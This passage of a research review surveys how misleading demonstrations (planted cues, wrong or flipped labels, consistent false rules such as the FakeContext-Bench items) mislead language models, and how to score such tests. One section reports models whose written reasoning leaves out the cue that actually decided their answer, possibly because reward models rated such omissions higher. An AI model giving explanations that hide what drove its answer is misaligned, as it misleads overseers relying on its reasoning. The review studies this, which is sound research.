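The second row of the table shows the results of a disambiguation test. The added material was a whole item from the dataset. It had ten misleading examples followed by a lucky or unlucky bet with the right answer, so one example contradicted the shortcut. Adding the item made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, helped the 62-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered the accuracy of the largest.

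Adding the solution steps to the solved example helped more, raising the 8-billion model's accuracy from 14.0% to 56.5% and the 62-billion model's from 61.3% to 90.8%. But in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, GPT-3.5 was misled even when it reasoned step by step. It gave the outcome-based answer 34 percentage points more often after misleading demonstrations than after demonstrations in which good bets lost and bad bets won.

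### Cues that explanations leave out

A model's written reasoning does not always show which rule the model used. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt in which the right option was (A) in every demonstration. According to the paper on bias-augmented training, models that saw this prompt argued for (A) on a new question by discussing only the question's content, without mentioning the pattern. The later paper's researchers checked 1,040 responses in which a model had followed one of their misleading cues, and for most kinds of cue they found no response that mentioned it.

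Reasoning models do better on this measure, though not well. Chua and Evans marked the right option with a black square in every demonstration, and also checked whether models that switched to the marked option said why. A second model judged the responses and accepted only those that described the square's effect on the answer. The reasoning models acknowledged the square in 17% (QwQ), 25% (DeepSeek R1) and 35% (Gemini) of the switched answers. The best of the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 3%.

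Chua and Evans suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores whole responses including the reasoning, and admitting that a square decided the answer may lower the score. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model and had it rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Excluding ties, it rated the response that didn't mention the cue higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. This evidence is indirect, since none of these developers used GPT-4o as their reward model.

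Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the comparison to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using hints in the question instead of patterns in demonstrations. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgments are counted. In an earlier comparison, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

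The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing something they had recognised. But a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and may leave out most of its content. A keyword match can also pick up a passing mention of a hint, which doesn't amount to an acknowledgement that the hint decided the answer.

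The most recent test resembling the always-(A) prompt found almost no effect. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions after three demonstrations whose right answer was always B. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Their accuracy on these questions was 1 to 10 points higher than with demonstrations with randomly placed answers, whereas a position shortcut would have lowered it.

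No explanation mentioned the position, but this isn't evidence of concealment, because the position hardly influenced the answers. The result also doesn't show that these models would resist a stronger pattern. With four options, three right answers share a letter by chance in one prompt out of 16, so the pattern was only weak evidence about the next answer. The models also had little need for it, since their accuracy was 86% to 92% without any demonstrations.

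When Afolabi and colleagues added a sentence to the same questions saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did.

### When correct demonstrations lower accuracy

Correct demonstrations can also mislead a model when the tester has not deliberately paired two features. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews from SST-2 to change their sentiment, and corrected the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative. They replaced a growing share of 32 demonstrations with edited ones and tested the models on ordinary reviews.

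Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% with no edited demonstrations and 94.7% with 16, but its accuracy fell to 88.2% with 24, 72.9% with 28 and 56.9% with all 32 edited. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. To check whether the models could no longer identify the task, Qiu and colleagues replaced demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." Accuracy then fell only slightly. The prompt also stated that the task was sentiment analysis.

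Their explanation is that negated examples make reversal seem part of the rule, so the model also applies it to ordinary reviews. The fully edited prompt is underspecified because, when every demonstration contains a negation, the labels fit both "judge the sentiment" and "give the opposite of what the sentiment word suggests." The two rules give different answers for an ordinary review, which makes it a conflict item. Any unedited demonstration rules out the second rule, which would explain why most of the accuracy loss came when few or none were left. But Llama-2-7B's final score is close to 50%, so it did not consistently reverse its answers. Either a mixture of the two rules or confusion would produce that score.

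The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models, which are much more recent, barely changed on this test. They were also stable on logic puzzles, where Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises without changing the reasoning or the answer. On the hard puzzles, with all eight demonstrations altered, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored without demonstrations.

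Reasoning models can lose accuracy even when the demonstrations are unaltered and closely related to the query. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) took solved problems with long, high-quality reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and placed those most similar to each test question in the prompt. They tested five open models with up to 32 billion weights. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

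Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to surface overlap. When a demonstration and a query share wording, the model treats them as the same problem and copies steps. Their main example is less convincing than it seems. Both problems involve the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration splits them into two groups that each sum to about 18, and the query asks about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each sum to 18, which they count as a misapplied step. But if each digit appears once, the conclusion is correct, even though the model may have copied the number from the demonstration. The digits sum to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The only possible difference here is 0, so each sum must be 18.

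A second example shows the danger better, although they classify it as a failure to transfer a method. The demonstration lists pairs of neighbours that may not occur together. In the query, people may choose any set from 16 chairs as long as no three chosen chairs are in a row, so two neighbouring chairs are allowed. The model applied the stricter condition that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent, and so solved a problem closer to the demonstration than to the query.

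Single cases can't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from overlap and how much from the length of the added text. Equally long demonstrations on unrelated problems would help separate the two. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested where the harm arises. They had two of the models write their reasoning with a demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before the final answer. Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary one-demonstration prompt but lower than without any demonstration, so some of the harm was already in the reasoning.

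## Wrong labels, conflicting examples and false rules

Unlike a planted cue, false labels can make a model more likely to answer even ordinary queries wrongly. The size of this effect depends on how many labels are false and whether the false labels agree with one another.

### When every label is wrong

Halawi and colleagues tested false labels on 14 text classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, news topics and other tasks. In the harshest condition, they permuted the labels by class, so every demonstration from one class had the same wrong label. For example, all sports stories might have the label "business", and all business stories the label "science". They sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, each with new demonstrations and a new permutation, and used between 0 and 40 demonstrations. Of the two milder conditions, one used random labels and the other used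 half correct and half permuted labels.

They also corrected for a model's fixed preference for one label. On two-label tasks, they counted an answer as correct if the true label's probability was above that label's median probability over the whole dataset, so a model that leans towards "positive" on every review gains no accuracy from that bias.

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost the following accuracy with 40 demonstrations, compared with 40 correct ones:

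| Labels in the demonstrations | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half correct, half permuted | 12 points |
| Random | 15 points |
| All permuted | 28 points |

With permuted labels, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 37.4%. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, fell from 61.7% to 45.2%. On most datasets, GPT-J's loss grew with the number of demonstrations.

The first two rows are similar because, on a task with two labels, random labels carry no information about which label belongs to which class, and a half-correct prompt supports both pairings equally. The accuracy lost in these rows is roughly what the model had gained from correct pairing. The further loss in the last row comes from examples that consistently support a false pairing.

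A model could also lose accuracy because contradictory material confuses it. Halawi and colleagues tested this on the nine datasets with more than two labels, since with only two labels every wrong answer is also the permuted one. They counted how often GPT-J predicted the label that the permutation assigned to the query. This rate rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and had doubled by the fortieth, so the model was learning the false pairing.

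### Why labels sometimes seem not to matter

A loss of 28 points seems hard to reconcile with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels usually reduced performance by no more than 5 points. With 16 demonstrations, their average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes caused larger losses. When they replaced the demonstrations' texts with sentences from an unrelated source, several models lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words reduced performance by 5 to 16 points under ordinary prompting. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

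The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, and Halawi and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with their own. The remaining difference probably has several causes. Random labels are a milder test than permuted ones, and Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations rather than 40. Some of their models also scored little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

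Averages hide a lot here as well. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 datasets with small changes to the set-up and fitted a straight line to the results:

> accuracy = a + b × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

The slope b is the number of accuracy points lost for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. In their own set-up it averaged 0.309, or about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels, which is close to Halawi and colleagues' figure for GPT-J. Across individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and wrong labels. The models could barely do the tasks in the datasets with slopes below 0.1.

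Yoo and colleagues found that wrong labels affected accuracy less with the "channel" scoring method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their results, than with the direct method. The channel method compares how probable the text is given each label, while the direct method compares how probable each label is given the text.

Pan and colleagues distinguish between recognising a task and learning one. In their tests, accuracy with random labels stayed almost flat as demonstrations were added, while accuracy with correct labels rose, at least in larger models. The gap was insignificant for small models with eight demonstrations and widened with larger models and more demonstrations. It is therefore fair to say that labels matter little for short prompts and small models on familiar tasks, but this doesn't imply that a model would ignore 40 examples of the same false pairing.

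Min and colleagues also found that demonstrations with only wrong labels were still better than none, but this doesn't always hold. When Krishna Kumar gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with swapped labels, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, from 90.4% with no demonstrations. This is probably because the prompt included an instruction that already named the task and the two labels, so the demonstrations added little useful information and the swapped labels only did harm.

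### One wrong example among correct ones

Prior knowledge protects models somewhat in all of these tests, because a model that can already recognise praise can partly ignore a false label. Jiao and colleagues removed this protection by choosing tasks that models cannot do without demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the four open models they tested, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scored 32% to 42% on the unknown operator, where guessing among three operators would give about 33%, and 3% to 8% on the invented vocabulary. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82% to 99% on the two tasks.

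Jiao and colleagues then corrupted a single demonstration, as in this example from their paper:

> 8 ? 6 = 14
>
> 3 ? 5 = 8
>
> 7 ? 2 = 5
>
> 9 ? 4 = 13
>
> 6 ? 3 = ?

Three of the examples fit addition and one fits subtraction. The intended answer is 9, and a model that follows the subtraction example will answer 3. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, on the operator task. The losses persisted with eight demonstrations, seven correct and one wrong. They also depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt, which does not affect the right answer.

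When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. There were only three operators, so a model that picked one of the two wrong ones at random would already match the corrupted example half the time.

If a model picked one demonstration at random and applied its rule, one wrong example would lower its accuracy by 25 points with four demonstrations, about 17 with six and 12.5 with eight. An average loss of 16 points is in the same range, so it could occur even if models gave the wrong example no more weight than each of the others, as long as they didn't follow the majority. Equal weighting can't explain the 58-point loss, because there a single example outweighed all the others.

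The operator prompt doesn't mention that an example might be wrong. No single operator fits all four lines, so the tester chose to treat the operator that fits the majority as correct. This is reasonable, since one wrong example is a more natural explanation than three.

### Noise that the model knows about

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, did tell the models that some examples might be wrong. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten examples of a hidden rule and asked for the rule as a Python function. They ran the function on ten new inputs and counted the task as solved only if it got all ten right. Some rules were ciphers, such as Caesar, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Others were operations on lists of numbers, such as sorting. In the noisy examples, random letters or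 numbers replaced parts of the correct output.

| Tasks solved | No noise | 1 in 10 wrong | 2 in 10 wrong | 3 in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48.0% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50.0% | 24.3% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% |

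The warning wasn't enough to make the models robust, but the table has no results without it, so we can't tell whether it helped. Oddly, GPT-4o improved on Caesar by seven tasks out of 100. Li, Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which moderate noise also raised accuracy.

Their most useful measure is a consistency score, the share of tasks whose outcome (solved or unsolved) is the same with and without noise. In one case they report no change in accuracy but a consistency of only 70%, so 15% of the tasks must have gone from solved to unsolved and another 15% from unsolved to solved. Equal accuracy on clean and misleading prompts can therefore hide large changes in which items a model gets right. Some of these changes would happen even without noise, since the models' scores also varied between repeated runs, and comparing two runs on clean examples would show how many.

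The noise in these tasks was random, so it offered no alternative rule to learn. Li, Wang and colleagues also set addition problems in base 7, 8 and 9, where the noisy examples were ordinary base-10 sums, which follow a rule that every model can already apply well. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step with one such sum among ten examples, its success rate fell from 22% to 8% in base 8 but rose from 3% to 8% in base 9. GPT-4o solved few tasks in either condition, so these figures are weak evidence that a familiar rule is more disruptive than random noise.

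### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning in long prompts

Many prompts for harder questions include worked reasoning as well as answers, and testers can falsify the two separately. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for three tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), questions about dates, and Coin Flip, in which the model has to track whether a coin is still heads up. Some demonstrations had sound reasoning and a false final answer, while others had false reasoning and the right answer. To falsify the reasoning in the mathematics problems, for instance, the testers swapped plus with minus, so "3 + 4 = 7" would become "3 − 4 = 7".

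Neither change made much difference with four or five demonstrations, but with 40, either one cut accuracy on the mathematics and date questions by about half. Results from short prompts, like those of Min and colleagues, can therefore make long prompts seem more robust than they are.

In Coin Flip, by contrast, false reasoning did little harm, but false answers produced the steepest decline of all. This is probably because Coin Flip has only two answers, "yes" and "no", so falsifying every answer creates a consistent opposite rule. Yang and colleagues found that the models learned this rule and systematically reversed their answers. In the other two tasks, the false answers were random numbers or dates, which no rule could predict.

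A model could also lose accuracy on the mathematics problems while still being able to solve them. If the demonstrations show correct working followed by an unrelated number, a model that imitates them perfectly will solve the problem and then write down the wrong answer. Scoring the working separately from the final answer would show how often this happens.

### A consistent false rule

In FakeContext-Bench, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, all the demonstrations in a prompt agree with one another but follow a false rule. A reader needs outside knowledge to tell that the rule is false, whereas a careful reader could spot a single wrong sum, or an answer that doesn't follow from the working, from the prompt alone.

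The benchmark has five questions on each of 700 false theories, for a total of 3,500. The questions cover seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. Li and colleagues adapted 200 of the theories from pseudoscience on the internet and wrote the other 500 in the same style. Every question has two different answers fixed in advance, one based on the established rule and one based on the false rule.

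In the "motion force" case, the false law uses an object's final velocity where physics uses the change in velocity. For the query, the false law gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, and physics gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8. The two agree only for an object that starts from rest, and none of the objects in the prompt does, so every demonstration contradicts physics:

| | Mass | Velocity | Time | False law | Physics |
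|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 kg | 10 to 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 N | 2 N |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 kg | 4 to 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 N | 4 N |
| Demonstration 3 | 5 kg | 7 to 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 N | 17.5 N |
| Query | 4 kg | 12 to 18 m/s | 3 s | 24 N | 8 N |

Li and colleagues tested six recent models. The last column gives what they call the Reality Rate, the share of answers that match the established rule among those that match either rule.

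| Model | Established rule's answer | False rule's answer | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

Five of the six models gave the false rule's answer more often than the established one. There appear to be no published results for models released since then.

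To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Li and colleagues removed parts of it and tested the Qwen3 base models, a family of smaller models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. Removing the writer's statement raised the Reality Rate by 7.5 points on average, removing the demonstrations raised it by 29.8, and removing both raised it by 43.8. The demonstrations evidently had a larger effect than the statement. But base models are trained to continue text, and three solved problems followed by an unsolved one strongly encourage them to continue the pattern. The frontier models in the table might respond more to the statement and less to the demonstrations.

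The last of these figures also shows a limit of the benchmark. With the whole prompt, the Qwen3 models for which Li and colleagues report scores had Reality Rates of 24% to 28%. Adding 43.8 points gives roughly 70%, so even without misleading context, about 30% of the answers that matched either rule matched the false one. Some of the false theories are presumably mistakes that the models would make without the demonstrations.

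### What the false rule's answer shows

A model that follows a planted word such as "movie" has relied on a surface feature and may have learned nothing about the task. To answer 24 newtons, however, a model has to identify the right quantities, ignore the initial velocity and apply the law to new numbers. This is what in-context learning normally requires. If the model made a mistake, it was using the rule where the tester thinks it should not be used.

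A low score on FakeContext-Bench may therefore indicate that a model is good at learning from examples, and it is not evidence that the model is bad at it. In the motion-force case, the prompt states the formula, so the model doesn't have to infer the rule. But the Qwen3 results suggest that the examples would usually be enough without the formula.

Whether 24 is a mistake depends on what the prompt asks for. Li and colleagues have a fair case for scoring it as one, because the prompt presents the law as the writer's own theory and then asks about a real object.

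The wording is less clear than that, though. The writer has just defined "motion force" as the object's "actual average net force", so the phrase meant to point the model back to physics is also the theory's name for its own quantity. The query immediately follows three solved examples and ends with "Answer:", the same word that introduces each of their solutions. A person given this prompt could reasonably think the writer wanted the fourth answer worked out like the others.

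This ambiguity is partly deliberate. Li and colleagues wanted to test whether models can judge a rule's authority from ordinary cues, so the prompts neither call the rule false nor tell the model to ignore it. But they didn't ask people to answer the questions. Human annotators only checked a sample of the automatic scorer's classifications, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had contractors confirm the intended answers to their questions about bets. Without a similar check, it is hard to tell how many of the answers that follow the false rule are factual errors and how many come from reasonable readings of an unclear request.

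Testing the models with clearer prompts would settle much of this. Some of the training prompts that Li and colleagues wrote describe a private way of counting letters and then add, "Answer the final query using ordinary letter counting." If adding a sentence like this to the benchmark prompts removed most of the 24s, the models had misread what the writer wanted. If the 24s remained, the models would be following the examples against an explicit request, which is much more worrying.

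Li and colleagues tested the opposite change, in which the prompt states that the unusual rule applies, so the false rule's answer becomes correct. They used it to check whether Qwen3-8B, after training with their method, was merely reacting to words such as "private". The model gave the same answer in 96.8% of cases whether the prompt described the rule as private or official. This rules out a crude reaction to the word, but only for prompts that state explicitly where the rule applies.

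### When following the examples counts as success

Flipped-label tests use nearly the same prompts as Halawi and colleagues' permuted condition, but the results are interpreted in the opposite way. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in a growing share of the demonstrations, up to all of them, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that learned the swapped labels should score below 50%.

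The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% when none of the examples' labels were swapped to 22.5% when all of them were. Measured against the swapped labels, its accuracy was 77.5%. Jerry Wei and colleagues count this as an ability, because the model followed the examples over what it had already learned about the label words. Halawi and colleagues call very similar behaviour harmful imitation. The right description depends on whether the prompt's writer wanted the labels swapped.

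The original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about 50%, and smaller models generally changed little. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of the labels. Later results suggest that this is too strong. Yang and colleagues saw a model with 8 billion weights reverse its answers on Coin Flip after many demonstrations with reasoning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers models with as few as 1.2 billion weights and counts the flipped label as correct, so high accuracy means that a model has learned the flipped labels. All of the models did so to some extent on tasks that depend on understanding a given text, such as detecting hate speech.

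Models can learn flipped labels to some extent, but usually not as well as ordinary ones. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gave LLaMa and Falcon models as many demonstrations as each model and task allowed, and the models still usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports the same difficulty on a task called Navigate, in which a model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the start. When "yes" and "no" were swapped in the correct answers, prompting alone did badly, while fine-tuned models did much better.

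Krishna Kumar reached the most pessimistic conclusion, that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot flip their labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of answers. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which always differ, so even a model that had learned the swap perfectly would score zero.

The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. With eight swapped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label on 47.4% of film reviews and the swapped label on 52.6%. It might have followed the examples about half the time, or guessed. The prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as usual, but every example had a swapped label, which made the task harder to interpret.

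Tasks with more labels help separate the two explanations. On AG News, which has four news topics, the same model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the label favoured by the false examples 20.8% of the time. An even spread of its wrong answers over the other three topics would have given each 18.7%. On SNLI, which has three labels, the false examples' label got 23.8%, compared with about 23% under an even spread. The false examples made the model much less accurate on both tasks, but its errors were only slightly more likely to follow the rule they demonstrated than an even spread would predict. In Halawi and colleagues' test of GPT-J, the errors did increasingly follow the false labels, but that test used up to five times as many demonstrations.

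## Scoring the answers

Suppose a tester gives a model the same 100 questions twice, once after correct demonstrations and once after misleading ones. The model gets 80 right the first time, 60 the second time and 52 both times:

| | Right when misled | Wrong when misled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose also that every question has one wrong answer that fits the shortcut, and that 30 of the 40 wrong answers in the misleading condition are of this kind. The usual measures then come out as follows:

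| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − misleading accuracy | 80 − 60 = 20 points |
| Relative drop | accuracy drop / clean accuracy | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Retention | right in both conditions / right when clean | 52 / 80 = 65% |
| Shortcut rate | shortcut answers / conflict items | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Rule share | rule answers / (rule answers + shortcut answers) | 60 / 90 = 67% |

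The model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean inputs and 60 on misleading ones, a relative drop of 25%. Only 52 questions were right on both, so it retained 65% of its correct answers. The other eight were right only on misleading inputs, which made the drop in accuracy smaller. The two accuracies alone don't determine retention, because the overlap could be from 40 to 60 questions, which would put retention between 50% and 75%.

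This can change which model looks more robust. Of the 140 tasks in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 122 with normal charts and 63 with misleading ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 85 and 63. Opus's accuracy fell by 42.1 points and Haiku's by only 15.7, which makes Haiku look far more robust. But 15 of Haiku's 63 successes with misleading charts were on tasks it had failed with normal ones, and its retention was 56.5%, not much better than Opus's 51.6%.

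Retention also has a weakness, because it counts changes that would happen between any two runs. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, a second clean run would "retain" only about 80% of the first run's successes, even with no misleading input. Retention therefore needs to be compared with a baseline from two clean runs, as does Li, Wang and colleagues' consistency score.

### Which wrong answer the model gives

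A wrong answer that matches the shortcut is stronger evidence of shortcut use than any other wrong answer, because a model that uses the shortcut would give it more often than a model that errs at random. On a question with four options, a model that picks a wrong option at random will pick the shortcut's answer a third of the time. At that rate, about 13 of the 40 errors in the example would match the shortcut, far fewer than the 30 that did.

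With two labels, all 40 errors match the shortcut's answer, whatever caused them. The shortcut rate is then 100% minus the accuracy on misleading inputs, so it adds no information. Only an accuracy well below 50% can still be evidence that the model uses the shortcut.

The charts benchmark allows a third kind of answer, an action that is valid on the page but irrelevant to the decision. Across thirteen agents, 689 runs that had succeeded with normal charts failed with misleading ones. In 616 of them the agent chose the action that the misleading chart favoured, in 25 it chose an irrelevant action, and in 48 it ran out of steps. This is good evidence that the charts steered the agents, though a confused agent might also avoid an obviously irrelevant action. A tester can check for this possibility by counting how often the model gives the shortcut's answer when nothing in the prompt favours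 it.

The rule share leaves out answers that match neither candidate. The measure comes from research on image classifiers, where testers combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and count how often the classifier names each one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same share as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first model can hardly use either feature.

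The share can also rise mainly because the other kind of answer becomes less common. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), masking and shrinking the test images raised shape answers from 21.4% to 89.1% of all shape or texture answers. But the proportion of images that got either answer fell from 65.8% to 42.7%. Multiplying these figures shows that shape answers rose from about 14% to 38% of all images, while texture answers fell from about 52% to 5%.

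Restricting the allowed answers causes a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that when classifiers could choose any label, they named the shape on 4% of a standard set of images and the texture on 21%. When the scorer considered only a preselected group of labels, they named the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. Shape's share of the shape and texture answers therefore rose from 16% to 40% with no change in the models. The same can happen when a tester compares only the probabilities of a language model's permitted label words. Reports of the rule share, like those of the Reality Rate in FakeContext-Bench, should therefore include the rate of "neither" answers.

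### Chance, floors and ceilings

Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give on average, such as 50% with two equally common labels. A particular guesser may do better by luck, and the best of several guessers usually will. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated what this means for testers who try many prompts and report the best one. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, then for t independent guessers:

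> probability that the best of them gets at most k right = F(k)^t

If ten guessers answer 100 two-label items at random, the best of them will get about 57.5% right on average. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations for each of six models on 16 tasks. The best score was above the ordinary chance level in 255 cases, but in 56 of these it was no better than the expected best score of as many random guessers as there were sets of demonstrations.

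Selecting prompts can also exaggerate an accuracy drop. If a tester picks the prompt with the highest clean accuracy and reports that same score as the baseline, the baseline includes some luck that the score on misleading inputs doesn't. Testing the chosen prompt on new items avoids this.

A floor effect occurs when a model has little accuracy to lose. Suppose one model falls from 55% to 50% on a two-label task and another from 95% to 75%. The first has the smaller drop but has lost everything it had above chance. A version of the relative drop takes this into account:

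> relative drop above chance = (clean accuracy − misleading accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance level)

This gives 100% for the first model and 44% for the second. The measure is unreliable when clean accuracy is close to chance, because a few lucky answers can then change the result greatly. Confusion alone can lower accuracy only to chance, but a model that cannot do the task and follows the cue can fall from 50% to zero on conflict items.

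A ceiling effect can hide differences between models when accuracy is near 100%. If a misleading prompt cuts the odds of a right answer to a third of their original value, a model that is right 50% of the time falls to 25%, but one that is right 95% of the time falls only to about 86%. Two models that both score 99% with and without the misleading material may differ a great deal on harder questions.

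### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can compare the misleading condition with correct demonstrations or with no demonstrations (zero-shot). Correct demonstrations are the better baseline for measuring the effect of false labels, because the prompts can be identical except for the labels. The zero-shot baseline shows whether a user would have been better off leaving the demonstrations out. Misleading demonstrations can produce higher accuracy than zero-shot but lower accuracy than correct ones, as the wrong labels did in Min and colleagues' tests.

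*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* combines both baselines in one ratio, which it limits to values between 0 and 1:

> label effect = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

Suppose accuracy is 70% with correct labels and 60% with random labels. If zero-shot accuracy is 30%, the ratio is 10/40, so correct labels account for a quarter of the gain from demonstrations. If zero-shot accuracy is 60%, the ratio is 10/10, so correct labels account for the whole gain, although random labels lower accuracy by 10 points in both cases. When demonstrations add almost nothing, as with Krishna Kumar's film reviews, the denominator is so small that the ratio means little.

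Scores also depend on whether the tester uses label calibration, which corrects for a model's preference for certain labels. A common method puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" after the demonstrations and rescales the label probabilities so that they are equal for this input. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, calibration generally raised accuracy with correct labels and made two models less sensitive to wrong ones. A model can look more robust with calibration than without it, so a fair comparison uses calibration in both conditions or in neither. The meaningless input should not contain the planted cue, because calibration would then partly cancel the effect the tester wants to measure.

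### Sampling error

A test uses only some of the questions that it could have used, so its accuracy is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for n independent questions with right-or-wrong scores:

> standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)
>
> 95% interval = accuracy ± 1.96 × standard error

An accuracy of 65% on 400 items has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 2.4 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends 4.7 points either way, from about 60% to 70%. The 65% retention in the opening example is calculated from only 80 questions, so its margin is about 10 points either way.

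For an accuracy drop, the tester should calculate the difference in score on each question. Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model in two conditions. In the example, the difference is −1 on 28 questions, +1 on 8 and 0 on the other 64. The drop of 20 points then has a margin of error of about 11 points, against 12 if the tester treats the two accuracies as unrelated. Pairing would reduce the margin more if the model had answered fewer than 8 questions correctly only when misled.

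Only the questions whose result changes provide information about the drop in accuracy. In the charts benchmark, one agent completed 57 of the 140 misleading tasks, and 60 after it received a guide to checking charts. With the guide, it newly solved 20 tasks and newly failed 17, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74).

The formula underestimates the error when questions come in related groups, such as variants of one template or FakeContext-Bench's questions on the same false theory. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and grouped calculations to more than two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing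 that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the correct margin would be about 8 to 12 points instead of 4.7.

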